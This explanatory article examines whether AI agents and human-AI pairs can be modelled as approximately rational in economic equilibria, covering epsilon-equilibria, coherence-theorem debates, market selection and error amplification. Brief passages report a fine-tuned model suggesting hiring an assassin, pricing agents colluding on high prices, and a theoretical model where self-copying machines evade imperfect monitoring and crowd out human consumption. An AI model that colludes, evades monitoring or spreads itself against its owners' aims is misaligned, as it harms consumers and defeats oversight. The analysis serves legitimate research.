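# Approximate rationality as an assumption in equilibrium models of AI agents and human-AI combinations

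## What does it mean to call an AI agent approximately rational, and why do equilibrium models need it?

Approximate rationality is the assumption that a decision-maker chooses nearly as well as it could, given what it wants and what it can do. Economists make this assumption, or the stricter one that choices are exactly optimal, when they predict what many interacting parties will do, such as firms choosing how much to produce, bidders in an auction, or governments negotiating a tariff. Until recently these parties were people and organisations, but they now include AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out actions towards a goal, for example when buying, pricing or negotiating. They also include human-AI combinations, in which a person and an AI system make one decision together, with the AI either advising the person or acting with the person's permission.

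Modern economics rests on theorems about markets of rational agents who pursue their own interests. Hadfield and Koh's survey *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) considers what happens to the predictions of those theorems when AI agents take part in markets. The answer depends on what a modeller assumes by calling an agent "rational", a term whose technical meaning differs a good deal from its everyday one.

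### Utility, best responses and equilibrium

A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes. If an agent prefers bundle A to bundle B and bundle B to bundle C, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking. So do 7,326, 12.6 and minus one million, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates. The economist Paul Samuelson removed psychology from the concept in 1938. Since then, utility has meant whatever an agent's behaviour consistently tends to make more probable, with no implication of pleasure or satisfaction. Economists can therefore assign utility functions to firms, countries and bees, and the concept doesn't exclude language models.

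Under uncertainty a bare ranking is too little, and the sizes of the numbers begin to matter. The expected utility of an action $a$ is its average utility across the possible states of the world $s$, weighted by the probability $P(s)$ that the agent gives to each:

$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

A game is a situation in which each player's utility depends on what the others do as well. Write $s_i$ for the strategy of player $i$ and $s_{-i}$ for the strategies of everyone else. A best response is a strategy that gives the player the most utility against those of the others:

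$$BR_i(s_{-i}) = \arg\max_{s_i} u_i(s_i, s_{-i})$$

In a Nash equilibrium every player is at a best response at once, so that nobody gains by changing only their own strategy. For every player $i$ and every alternative $s_i$,

$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*)$$

Competitive equilibrium, also called market-clearing equilibrium, suits markets with so many traders that none can move a price. Trader $i$ owns goods $e_i$, takes the prices $p$ as given, and picks the bundle $x_i$ that maximises its utility $u_i(x_i)$ among those it can afford, $p \cdot x_i \le p \cdot e_i$. Prices are in equilibrium when total demand equals total supply, $\sum_i x_i = \sum_i e_i$. Traders respond to prices and not to one another, but the modeller still assumes that each maximises utility.

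Approximate rationality loosens the maximisation by a margin, written $\varepsilon$ (epsilon). A strategy is an epsilon-best response if

$$u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \ge \max_{s_i'} u_i(s_i', s_{-i}) - \varepsilon$$

and a set of strategies in which every player meets this condition is an epsilon-equilibrium. *Near Rationality and Competitive Equilibria in Networked Systems* describes its players as "satisfied to get close to" a best response. *On the existence of pure epsilon-equilibria* (2025) interprets epsilon as the level of deviation from optimising behaviour, and lists uses of the idea going back to Roy Radner's work on repeated games in 1980. An AI agent is approximately rational in this sense when it gives up little utility compared with the best choice open to it.

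Augustin Cournot's model of two competing firms shows how the definitions fit together. According to Myerson (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory*, the first clear application of Nash equilibrium in a precise mathematical model was in Cournot's 1838 book, more than a century before John Nash defined the concept. Suppose two firms sell the same good, have no costs, and face a price of 12 minus their total output. Firm 1 earns $q_1(12 - q_1 - q_2)$, so its best response is to produce $(12 - q_2)/2$. The same holds for firm 2, with the outputs swapped. Each firm's output is a best response to the other's only when both produce 4. The price is then 4 and each firm earns 16.

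Suppose an AI agent sets firm 1's output at 4.5 while firm 2 stays at 4. The price falls to 3.5 and firm 1 earns 15.75. This is 0.25, or 1.6%, less than it could have earned, although its output is 12.5% too high. The loss is small because the profit curve is flat near its top. Against a rival producing 4, firm 1 earns $16 - (q_1 - 4)^2$, so any output between 3.5 and 4.5 keeps it within 1.6% of its best profit. Firm 2 could gain only 0.0625 by adjusting to the mistake. Neither firm can therefore gain more than 0.25 by changing its own output, which makes the pair of outputs an epsilon-equilibrium with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, even though the mistake costs firm 2 more than it costs firm 1.

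Whether 0.25 counts as small depends on the units. A percentage loss in profit is meaningful because profit has a natural zero. A utility function inferred from someone's choices has no natural zero, so a modeller can add 1,000 to every utility without changing any predicted choice, and any loss will then look tiny as a percentage. Calling an agent nearly optimal therefore requires specifying both the objective and the scale used to measure losses.

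### Three claims behind one word

Calling an AI agent rational can mean that its choices are consistent, that they are nearly optimal for a known goal, or only that it behaves as if it were optimising.

Consistency concerns how an agent's choices fit together. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and later Leonard Savage, proved that if an agent's preferences obey certain conditions, the agent can be described as maximising the expected value of some utility function. One such condition is transitivity, which requires that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Economists look for such a function through revealed preference, inferring what a party prefers from what it chose when other options were affordable. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Decision Theory*, call consistency a minimal account of rationality, one that leaves aside which desires are appropriate and which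 beliefs are reasonable.

Near-optimality has to be judged by an outside standard, such as profit or a client's instructions, and an agent can be consistent without being near-optimal, or the reverse. An AI agent that always produces 6 units against a rival's 4 is perfectly consistent. Its choice is exactly optimal for an owner who values each unit sold at 4 on top of the profit from it. Judged by profit alone, the agent falls short, because its profit of 12 is 25% below the maximum. Another agent facing the same rival might vary its output between 3.5 and 4.5 from day to day for no reason. No strict ranking of outputs fits its choices, yet it never loses more than 1.6% of the profit it could have made.

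The "as if" claim is only about behaviour. Natural, cultural or market selection can build economically rational dispositions without any deliberation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and a modeller who takes this view need not care whether a language model reasons about payoffs. But a good fit in familiar conditions does not guarantee a good fit in new ones. Suppose pricing software learned by trial and error to produce 4 in the two-firm market. An observer would rightly describe it as maximising profit. If a third firm enters with the same software and all three keep producing 4, total output is 12 and the price is zero, whereas in the three-firm equilibrium each firm produces 3.

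A rational agent need not be selfish. Shoham and Leyton-Brown warn in their textbook *Multiagent Systems* (2008) that "self-interested" agents do not necessarily want to harm each other or care only about themselves. A utility function can give weight to other people's welfare. A donor who spreads a budget across charities to save the most lives is maximising utility in the full technical sense, and so is a fraudster who picks victims with equal care. Rationality is therefore no evidence that an AI system has good goals or is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its designers or users intended. Hadfield and Koh accept that AI agents are optimisers but add that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They compare the problem to an employment contract that cannot cover every contingency, because a designer's specification of rewards is also incomplete. A modeller can therefore mispredict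 the behaviour of a perfectly rational agent by assuming the wrong utility function.

### What the assumption does in a model

Knowing the payoffs is not enough to predict what agents will do. In the two-firm market, someone who knows the demand curve can work out what each firm would earn at every pair of outputs, but still not know which pair will occur. Assuming that each firm maximises its profit provides most of what is missing.

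The assumption also lets the modeller predict what would happen under different rules. Suppose the government introduces a tax of 3 on every unit sold. Past data can't show the effect of the tax, because they only record that each firm produces 4 at a price of 4 without it. With the assumption, firm 1's best response becomes $(9 - q_2)/2$, each firm cuts its output to 3, and the price rises to 6. Buyers therefore pay 2 of the 3 in tax.

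Experiments regularly contradict perfect rationality, but Myerson gives three reasons why economists assume it anyway. First, when he wrote, nobody had developed an equally reliable and tractable theory of foolish behaviour. Second, people probably come closer to perfect rationality over the long run and when stakes are high. Third, and most compelling to him, economists use these models to judge institutions and proposed reforms. If a model shows careless people doing badly in a market, the remedy might be a better market or better-educated people. Assuming that people make no mistakes removes this ambiguity, because any bad outcome must then come from the market's rules.

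The argument applies fairly well to AI agents, with retraining in place of education. A regulator who wants to know whether an auction design invites manipulation has good reason to test it on flawless bidders, whatever today's AI systems are like. But the argument justifies assuming rationality only to diagnose flaws in a design, not to forecast next year's prices, because the forecast will be wrong if the real agents make mistakes that affect prices. Hadfield and Koh caution that even slight differences between how humans and AI agents behave can grow when many of them interact.

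### Why rational players are not enough

Perfectly rational players can miss an equilibrium. Under the usual definition, which Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) adopt in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, a player is rational if they maximise utility given their beliefs, and those beliefs may be false. Suppose each of the two firms expects the other to produce 6. Each then produces 3, the best response to that belief, so the price is 6 and each earns 18. This is not an equilibrium, because either firm could have earned 20.25 by producing 4.5 while the other produced 3. Each firm has lost 11% of what it could have earned, even though neither made an error of reasoning.

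Aumann and Brandenburger show that if every player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others have chosen, the choices form a Nash equilibrium. This follows from the definition, since each player is maximising against the others' actual choices. When two players can only guess at each other's choices, it is enough that both know the game, know that the other is rational and know what the other expects. Their expectations then form an equilibrium. With three or more players, the result also assumes that they started from the same probabilities before receiving their separate information, and that their expectations are common knowledge, so that all know them, all know that all know them, and so on. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and players can reach an equilibrium by accident while knowing very little.

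Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, call full rationality an extremely demanding standard because a player who believes the opponent is rational needs beliefs about the opponent's beliefs, then about the opponent's beliefs about those, without end. Competitive equilibrium requires less, since traders in a large market need to know the prices but can ignore each other's thinking. Assuming that AI agents are approximately rational therefore comes closer to being enough in a model of a commodity exchange than in a model of two negotiators, where the outcome also depends on whether each side judges the other correctly.

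An equilibrium may also fail to exist, depending on what "almost rational" means. *Will AI Trade?* (2025) defines the term by computing power instead of lost utility. Its agents have immense but finite resources and always use them fully. It starts from a classic theorem that rational agents with the same prior beliefs should not trade on private information, because an offer to trade reveals too much. Agents that differ slightly in computing power settle into that no-trade equilibrium, but in some games agents with identical power may keep adjusting to one another without reaching a stable equilibrium.

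### A 2026 model of trade between humans and AI agents

In *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026), Cai, Lu and colleagues apply exact rationality to an economy that contains both humans and AI agents. Each agent produces services and buys them, and a fixed stock of money circulates. Take two agents, a person A and an AI agent B. A spends a share $p$ of its money on B's services and the rest on its own production, while B spends a share $q$ on A's services. A dollar gives A utility $a$ at home and $b$ when spent on B. For B the figures are $d$ at home and $c$ when spent on A. The shares stay constant, so the money settles into a long-run pattern in which A holds $q/(p+q)$ of it. A's utility per period is then

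$$V_A = \frac{q}{p+q}\,\big[\,pb + (1-p)a\,\big]$$

Buying from a better producer raises the term in brackets but lowers the fraction in front, because money that A spends on B comes back only as fast as B buys from A. The case most favourable to A is when B spends everything on A's services ($q = 1$). If A then buys nothing from B, it ends up holding all the money and gets $a$. If A spends everything on B, it holds half the money on average and gets $b/2$. So A buys only if $b \ge 2a$, and by the same reasoning B buys only if $c \ge 2d$.

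The model's trade condition is that each side must at least double its utility per dollar by buying from the other. If either side falls short, the only equilibrium is no trade, so even an AI agent whose work is 90% better than the person's own finds no customer. No trade remains an equilibrium when both sides meet the condition, because neither gains by buying from a partner who never buys back. When both exceed it, rationality alone does not select among the three equilibria: no trade, full trade, and partial trade with $p = d/(c-d)$ and $q = a/(b-a)$.

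The paper's title comes from a version with two powerful AI agents and two humans, in which every buyer gets more per dollar from either AI agent than from either human. The AI agents then buy only from themselves and each other. Money a human spends on them never returns to the humans, so in equilibrium the humans do not buy from them at all.

The model assumes rationality at a single step. The formula for $V_A$ holds however well or badly the agents choose their spending, but Cai and colleagues then have each agent pick the share that maximises its own utility, given the other's share. Every result about who trades with whom follows from that step. An "agent" in the model may be a human, an AI or an "entity of collaborative AI/human agents", so the model also assumes, without a separate argument, that human-AI combinations are exact optimisers.

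The doubling rule holds for exactly rational agents but can fail for approximately rational ones. Let $a = d = 1$ and $b = c = 1.9$, just short of the trade condition. With exact optimisers the only equilibrium is no trade, and if each side starts with half the money, each gets 0.5. Under full trade each would get 0.95. Either side could gain at most 0.05 by abandoning full trade, so full trade is an epsilon-equilibrium with $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Agents who overlook a gain of that size could go on trading and be almost twice as well off as exact optimisers.

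*Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, shows that a rational agent's choices also depend heavily on the goal the modeller gives it. One unit of wealth passes among two humans and an AI agent. The first human gets a reward of 100 by buying from the AI agent, which keeps the wealth for good, or 5 by buying from the second human, who will spend it on the first human's services in the next round. Future rewards are discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per round, so steady trade with the second human is worth $5/(1-\gamma^2)$. This exceeds 100 only if $\gamma$ is above roughly 0.975, in which case the first human rejects the AI agent's offer. With $\gamma = 0.9$, trade between the humans is worth only about 26, and an equally rational person buys from the AI agent.

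## What reasons are there to expect AI systems to be approximately rational?

Cai, Lu and colleagues gave no argument for treating the AI agents in their trade model as optimisers. Others defend the assumption by pointing to how developers build AI systems, the losses an inconsistent agent would suffer, competition, and the prudence of planning for capable machines. These arguments support different conclusions, and only some give economists reason to expect that an AI agent will pursue a known goal nearly as well as it could.

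### Building by optimisation

Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, described AI researchers as trying to construct "a synthetic homo economicus", the perfectly rational agent of neoclassical economics. They called this machine *machina economicus* and thought that if researchers came close to building it, economists' theories of how to design rules and incentives might fit AI agents better than they fit people.

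The way AI systems are trained gives some reason to expect approximate rationality. Developers choose a numerical objective and adjust a system until it scores well. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, treats this objective as equivalent to the economist's utility function, whether developers call it a loss, reward or value function. In reinforcement learning, for example, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Naudé expects such error correction to push AI agents towards textbook rationality, because they face fewer computational limits than people and can unlearn biases. He also cites a successful use of "as if" rationality, in which Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy modelled image-recognition networks as utility maximisers that lose some utility by acquiring information, and predicted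 the performance of 200 of them with more than 94% accuracy.

Training a system to do well on an objective does not necessarily make the system pursue an objective itself. Training produces good scores on the training objective under the training conditions, whereas an economic model assumes that the system makes good choices by a client's objective in a market. Developers build most current AI agents on large language models, which first learn to predict the next word of a text. Hadfield and Koh describe the models' ability to pursue goals as a strange by-product of that training. Developers then add fine-tuning, filters and hidden instructions.

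A perfect predictor of human text would reproduce human mistakes. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, regard language models as "implicit computational models of humans" because of how developers train and design them. They ran versions of classic economic experiments on the models, including Samuelson and Zeckhauser's (1988) work on status quo bias, and got results qualitatively similar to the originals. The models' training and design are therefore a reason to expect human-like error as well as optimisation. The balance probably depends on how much of a model's training rewarded success at similar tasks.

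Good performance may also fail to carry over to new conditions. Naudé describes work by Kuriksha on artificial agents that learned how much of their income to save. Agents that had learned to save optimally when poor did not do so when rich, and vice versa. Hadfield and Koh describe a language model that researchers fine-tuned to write security flaws into code. The model then suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin.

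Some problems are too hard for any machine to solve optimally. In *The unintended consequences of rationality*, a 2015 interview published by Harvard's engineering school, Parkes pointed out that it had taken decades of research to produce an algorithm that effectively solved just one restricted, two-player form of poker. Parkes did not expect AI to become fully rational in complex real-world settings, and thought that *machina economicus* might need its own economic theories. AI systems have improved enormously since then, but they still have finite computing power.

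Naudé argues that expected utility theory suits AI only in what Leonard Savage called "small worlds", where an agent can foresee the possible outcomes and give each a probability. In a large world, an agent cannot plan for some situations until it reaches them. Naudé said that the narrow AI systems of 2023 all operated in small worlds, but many AI agents now operate in large ones. A sealed-bid auction with known rules is a small world. Hadfield and Koh give an example of an open-ended instruction that is not, which is to turn \$100,000 into \$1 million on a retail website within a few months. The design argument gives good grounds for expecting near-optimal bidding from an agent whose developers trained it on auctions of the same kind, but much weaker grounds for expecting near-optimal behaviour from an agent given the retail task.

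### Money pumps

Another argument is that inconsistent preferences can cost an agent money, however the agent came about. Suppose an AI purchasing agent starts with contract A, one of three cloud-computing contracts. It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and it will pay \$1 to exchange its contract for one it prefers.

1. A trader offers C in return for A and \$1. The agent prefers C to A, so it accepts.
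2. The trader offers B in return for C and \$1. The agent prefers B to C, so it accepts.
3. The trader offers A in return for B and \$1. The agent prefers A to B, so it accepts.

The agent now has what it started with, but \$3 less money. A hundred rounds would cost it \$300. Economists and philosophers call such a sequence a money pump.

Each swap costs only \$1, so an observer who checked one trade at a time might call the agent approximately rational. Large losses require repeated swaps and a trader who knows the agent's preferences and has the chance to exploit them. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, therefore treats the argument as describing a pressure on agents, and grants that the situations in which an agent loses by being inconsistent may never arise.

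Avoiding money pumps also does little to restrict an agent's goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes a traveller whose circular preferences keep them paying for taxis between the same cities. Any consistent ranking of the cities would end the waste, whether it put Berkeley above San Francisco or below it.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

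Many writers on AI safety have concluded from money pumps that advanced AI systems will be expected utility maximisers. They argue that such systems will avoid dominated strategies, meaning those for which some available alternative is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. According to these writers, "coherence theorems" prove that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no such theorem exists.

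The best known of the theorems that these writers cite is von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Its conditions for describing an agent as an expected utility maximiser, which are necessary as well as sufficient, are four axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
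- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, leaves the preference between them unchanged.
- **Continuity:** a strict preference survives a small enough chance of something much better or much worse.

The theorem is not about losing money. Dutch book arguments are about sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem comes closest because it links undominated policies to expected utility, but its proof assumes complete and transitive preferences.

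Thornley focuses on completeness. An agent may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none after someone adds a dollar to the egg. An indifferent agent would prefer the egg with the dollar. Thornley calls the first agent's lack of preference a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent an agent that has one.

A trader can try to exploit the gap. Let A− be a slightly worse version of A, and suppose the agent has a gap between B and each of them. It might swap A for B, then B for A−, and end up with something strictly worse than it started with. But its preferences do not force it to make either swap, and it can follow the rule of never choosing an option that is strictly worse, by its own preferences, than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up A will then refuse A−. Thornley shows that this rule protects the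 agent from every money pump meant to exploit incomplete preferences. The rule also never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last trade to the first.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022. His arguments for the other three assume completeness, and his argument for completeness assumes that past options have no bearing on which choice is rational now. Thornley answers that even if this principle of rationality is correct, it gives no reason to predict that a capable AI system would ignore its own past choices when remembering them protects it from money pumps.

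In the discussion under *There are no coherence theorems*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that money-pump theorems do exist, and proved one. It shows that if an agent can state how much it would pay to move from any situation to any other, and nobody can pump it for money, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that an absence of cycles is weaker than the transitivity that expected utility requires. They eventually agreed on the mathematical point that an agent with complete preferences that avoids dominated strategies must be representable as an expected utility maximiser.

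People still disagreed about whether real AI systems will have complete preferences. Oliver Habryka found completeness reasonable and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and economically useful system without it. Jan Kulveit replied that no real agent has complete preferences, because every comparison uses computing power. David Johnston added that closing some gaps in preferences might take a hundred times as much thought, while closing them arbitrarily could create cyclic preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) likewise concludes that maximising expected utility is not always a good use of limited resources.

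John Wentworth and David Lorell tried to show in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that agents will want to close the gaps in their preferences. Suppose two friends share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. One ranks pepperoni above mushroom above anchovy, and the other ranks anchovy above pepperoni above mushroom. The first vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy and the second vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni. Before they are offered any changes, they can agree that each will give up his veto with some probability. If they choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both prefer. This agreement makes the pair behave more like a single utility maximiser.

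Wentworth and Lorell do not present this as a rigorous proof. The argument assumes that the friends have the same beliefs about which offers will come, and that they plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. The setting also differs from Thornley's because his agent knows the trades in advance, while the friends face random offers. The argument is strongest for systems whose parts can make binding agreements.

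Training can also remove the pressure to be consistent. *Absolutist AI* (2023) considers a system whose developers punish it for taking too great a risk of killing someone, whatever the benefit. Such a system does not maximise expected value, but it loses no reward by refusing a supposedly advantageous gamble with someone's life, so further training will not teach it to accept.

Money pumps therefore give a fairly good reason to expect few cycles in the preferences of a capable agent that often trades with people who would exploit any cycles, but they do not establish that a utility function exists. This matters for modelling because a buyer who is indifferent between two suppliers will switch as soon as one cuts its price by a dollar, while a buyer with a preferential gap may stay put through a range of price cuts. A model that treats the gap as indifference will then overestimate how strongly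 demand responds to prices.

### Selection, and what it selects for

Economists have long defended the assumption of rational firms without claiming that managers are good at optimising. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that markets reward firms that make a profit, whether by calculation or by luck. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists may treat firms as if they maximised profits, because firms that stray far from profit maximisation lose ground to those that stay close to it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI, suggesting that competition may, over time, favour agents whose behaviour maximising models describe well, even if nobody designed them to behave that way.

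Market selection takes time, and somebody has to notice the losses. A trading firm will quickly drop software that loses money. A household whose shopping agent overpays by 3% may never find out, and the agent's supplier will stay in business. Developers also replace their models often, so a market may have little time to weed out the bad ones.

Even when selection works well, it favours whatever makes firms or software spread, which may differ from what their owners want. The difference is extreme in the model in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024). Each firm runs one machine, which consists of hardware and the software that controls it. The firm chooses how much electricity to use. The software uses the output to make up to $h$ new machines, each with a copy of the same software, and turns the rest into consumer goods. Production uses up the old machine,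 so the efficient software makes exactly one replacement ($h = 1$). Firms maximise profits, consumers want more goods, and prices clear every market.

Now suppose a copying error produces a few machines with $h$ slightly above 1. If buyers can read the software perfectly, prices for the faulty machines can be low enough that firms give them less electricity, and they don't multiply. If buyers cannot tell machines apart, the faulty ones receive the same electricity as the rest, make more copies of themselves and displace the others. The only stable equilibrium is then one in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

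The surprising result concerns the cases in between. Suppose buyers observe how many machines a firm produced, with an error of at most $a$ in either direction. A faulty machine gives itself away only when the observed number is above $1 + a$, the highest that an efficient machine could generate. If $G$ is the cumulative distribution of the error, a faulty variety multiplies in each generation by at least

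$$h \, G(1 + a - h)$$

even if the market destroys all the offspring of every machine it catches. Take $a = 0.1$, with errors that become steadily rarer towards the limits (a triangular distribution). A machine with $h = 1.01$ then makes 1% more copies, and buyers catch it only 0.5% of the time. Its numbers grow by a factor of at least $1.01 \times 0.995$, or about 1.005, per generation. While the variety is too rare to affect prices, that adds up to roughly a 140-fold increase over 1,000 generations. More precise monitoring shrinks the faults that can spread but never eliminates them, because for a small enough fault the risk of detection falls faster than the reproductive advantage. Ely and Szentes prove that any imperfection in monitoring, however slight, leaves the equilibrium with zero consumption as the only stable one.

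This outcome depends on the assumptions that machines copy their own software, that people cannot rewrite it, and that buyers learn about it only by observing output. Real developers test models before selling them and can retrain or withdraw faulty ones. The theorem also doesn't establish how long a takeover would take, and with very good monitoring it could be extremely slow. The model is therefore unconvincing as a forecast. But it is a counterexample to the idea that competition among rational firms must produce AI that is rational by its owners' standards, since the surviving machines are near-optimal at copying themselves but very bad at making anything people want.

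More ordinary markets can have the same problem on a smaller scale. Hadfield and Koh suggest that an AI company might sell pricing agents that are good at keeping prices above the competitive level when they meet one another. These agents would spread as sellers bought them. An economist who inferred from the agents' success that each one plays a best response in a one-off pricing game would predict prices that are too low.

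### Assuming rationality as a precaution

A modeller can also assume that AI agents are rational without believing that they are. In its research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, the UK government's AI Security Institute hopes that modelling AI agents as strategic will make alignment methods "robust to capabilities improvements". A safeguard that works only because current models miss an opportunity may fail with more capable ones. The agenda also lists the effects of bounded rationality as an open problem.

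The aim resembles Myerson's case for testing institutions on flawless players, but AISI also wants to allow for actions that nobody has thought of. Its agenda cites a 2015 result by Carroll, who showed that when a principal does not know everything an agent can do, the best contract is linear, paying the agent a fixed share of what it produces. The proof assumes that the agent cannot severely harm the principal, for example through sabotage. AISI is unwilling to assume this of AI agents and asks what the best arrangement would be without that assumption.

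However, assuming perfect rationality is not always cautious. Suppose an AI agent can gain 10 by breaking a market rule, and a regulator catches it one time in five and fines it 60. The expected fine is 12, so a perfectly rational agent obeys. An agent that overlooks losses of up to 3 might break the rule anyway, since its expected loss is only 2. To deter every such agent, the regulator needs a fine above 65. Assuming perfect rationality is prudent when the danger is that an agent will find a loophole, but it is safer to allow for mistakes when safety depends on the agent responding correctly to incentives.

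### Unknown goals and humans in the loop

Hadfield and Koh accept much of the design argument but doubt that it lets economists apply their models of people to AI agents unchanged. They consider the evidence on AI behaviour too thin, and note that findings about current models may not hold for the next generation. They also doubt that anyone can be sure what AI agents are optimising, which makes it less informative to call them optimisers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that a utility function can trivially describe many kinds of behaviour, including that of an "agent" that does nothing. If the goal can be anything, assuming rationality rules out almost no behaviour. To make predictions, economists also need independent evidence of the goal, such as a trading firm's profit records or a well-tested reward function.

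Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, warns that systems with humans in the loop may run on a complex network of heuristics "not easily captured in a utility function". He gives the same warning about opaque AI agents that developers train by evolutionary methods, so he evidently does not expect selection to produce agents with simple utility functions.

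A person and their AI agent can be inconsistent as a pair even when each is consistent alone. Suppose the person ranks three suppliers A, B, C, and the agent ranks them C, A, B. The person chooses between A and B and between B and C, but leaves choices between A and C to the agent. Together they choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, which is the kind of cycle a money pump exploits. The design argument covers only the agent, because nobody trained the pair as a unit. Competition might eventually eliminate firms that divide decisions this badly, but households face little such pressure.

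Only the design argument supports expecting AI agents to pursue a goal the modeller knows near-optimally, and mainly where the task closely resembles the training and developers rewarded the outcome the client wants. The selection argument also supports near-optimality, but at surviving and spreading, which matches the owner's goal only if buyers can observe and reward what they care about. The money-pump argument supports a limited form of consistency, the absence of exploitable cycles in an agent's preferences, and doesn't show how well the agent serves anyone. The precautionary argument is a modelling convenience. It can justify stress-testing a market on perfect optimisers even if no AI agent ever becomes one.

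## How large an error can an equilibrium prediction absorb?

A mistake that leaves an agent barely worse off can still shift a market noticeably, as George Akerlof and Janet Yellen showed in *Can Small Deviations from Rationality Make Significant Differences to Economic Equilibria?* (1985). This matters for economists who model AI agents as rational, because they usually hope that small departures from rationality will cause only small errors in their forecasts. Evidence that an AI agent earns 99% of the best possible profit doesn't show that a forecast based on perfect rationality will be 99% accurate.

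### Why a cheap mistake can move a market

Let $u(x,z)$ be an agent's utility from action $x$ when everything outside its control is $z$, and let $x^*$ be its best action. If utility has a smooth peak, then after a small error $e$ it is approximately

$$u(x^*+e,\,z) \approx u(x^*,z) + u_x\,e + \tfrac{1}{2}u_{xx}\,e^2$$

where $u_x$ and $u_{xx}$ are the slope and curvature of utility at $x^*$. The slope is zero at a peak, so the agent loses only about $\tfrac{1}{2}|u_{xx}|e^2$. Economists call this a second-order loss because it shrinks with the square of the error, so that an error ten times smaller costs a hundred times less. But the agent did not choose $x^*$ to maximise anyone else's utility or to keep the price steady. For other people's profits and for the price, the slope is generally not zero, and the effect is first-order, meaning that it is proportional to $e$.

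In the two-firm market, each firm produces 4 in equilibrium and the price is 4. If firm 1 produces $4+e$ while firm 2 stays at 4, the results are

$$\text{price} = 4 - e, \qquad \text{profit}_1 = 16 - e^2, \qquad \text{profit}_2 = 16 - 4e$$

With $e = 0.5$, firm 1 loses 1.6% of its profit, while the price and firm 2's profit both fall by 12.5%. If firm 1 produces 1% too much, it loses 0.01% of its profit, but the price still falls by 1%. As the firm becomes more careful, its own loss therefore shrinks much faster than the error in the price forecast.

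Because the firms were already restricting output, such mistakes can increase the total gains from trade. When $e = 0.5$, buyers gain 4.125 and the two firms together lose 2.25. In a market where the price already equals the cost of production, a small mistake would have only a second-order effect on the total gains from trade, but it would still move the price in proportion to its size.

Akerlof and Yellen were particularly interested in agents who fail to adjust when circumstances change. Suppose the government introduces a tax of 0.30 on each unit the two firms sell. If both respond optimally, each cuts its output to 3.9 and the price rises to 4.20. If both keep producing 4, the price doesn't change, and neither firm could gain more than 0.0225, or 0.15% of its profit, by changing its own output. An economist who assumed optimal responses would predict that buyers pay two-thirds of the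 tax, but they would pay none of it, even though both firms are very close to optimal. Pricing software that its owner seldom updates could easily fail to adjust in this way.

The argument requires the payoff to have a smooth peak, and in some situations it doesn't. Suppose an item is worth 100 to a bidder, the highest rival bid is 60, and the winner pays their own bid. A bid of 60.01 earns 39.99, while a bid of 59.99 earns nothing. A bidder who knows the rival's bid therefore has a strong incentive to be accurate to the cent. Uncertainty about the rival's bid usually smooths the peak, because a slightly lower bid then only slightly reduces the chance of winning.

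### When agents respond to one another

Other agents usually react to a mistake, and their reactions can enlarge or shrink its effect. Suppose each of many agents wants to choose $a + b\bar{x}$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average action and $b$ lies between −1 and 1. When $b$ is positive, actions are strategic complements, so an agent wants to raise its action when others raise theirs, as when sellers raise prices because competitors have. When $b$ is negative, actions are strategic substitutes, as with the two firms, each of which cuts its output if the other expands.

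Now let a share $s$ of the agents aim too high by $e$. The average then satisfies $\bar{x} = a + b\bar{x} + se$, which gives

$$\bar{x} = \frac{a}{1-b} + \frac{se}{1-b}$$

If a fifth of the agents aim too high by 0.1, the direct effect on the average is 0.02. With $b = 0.9$, everyone responds by adding 0.9 times that amount, then 0.9 times the addition, and so on until the average has risen by 0.2. That is twice the 0.1 mistake, which only a fifth of the agents made. With $b = -0.9$, agents respond to the rise by cutting back, and the average ends up only about 0.01 higher.

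This gives a rough measure of how much error a forecast can absorb. Suppose an error of size $e$ costs an agent $ke^2$, and all the agents err in the same direction, each losing at most $L$. Their errors can be as large as $\sqrt{L/k}$, so the forecast of the average is sure to be within $D$ of the truth only if

$$L \le k\,(1-b)^2 D^2$$

The tolerable loss is 361 times smaller at $b = 0.9$ than at $b = -0.9$, so AI agents that are rational enough for a model of competing producers may not be nearly rational enough for a model of investors who follow one another.

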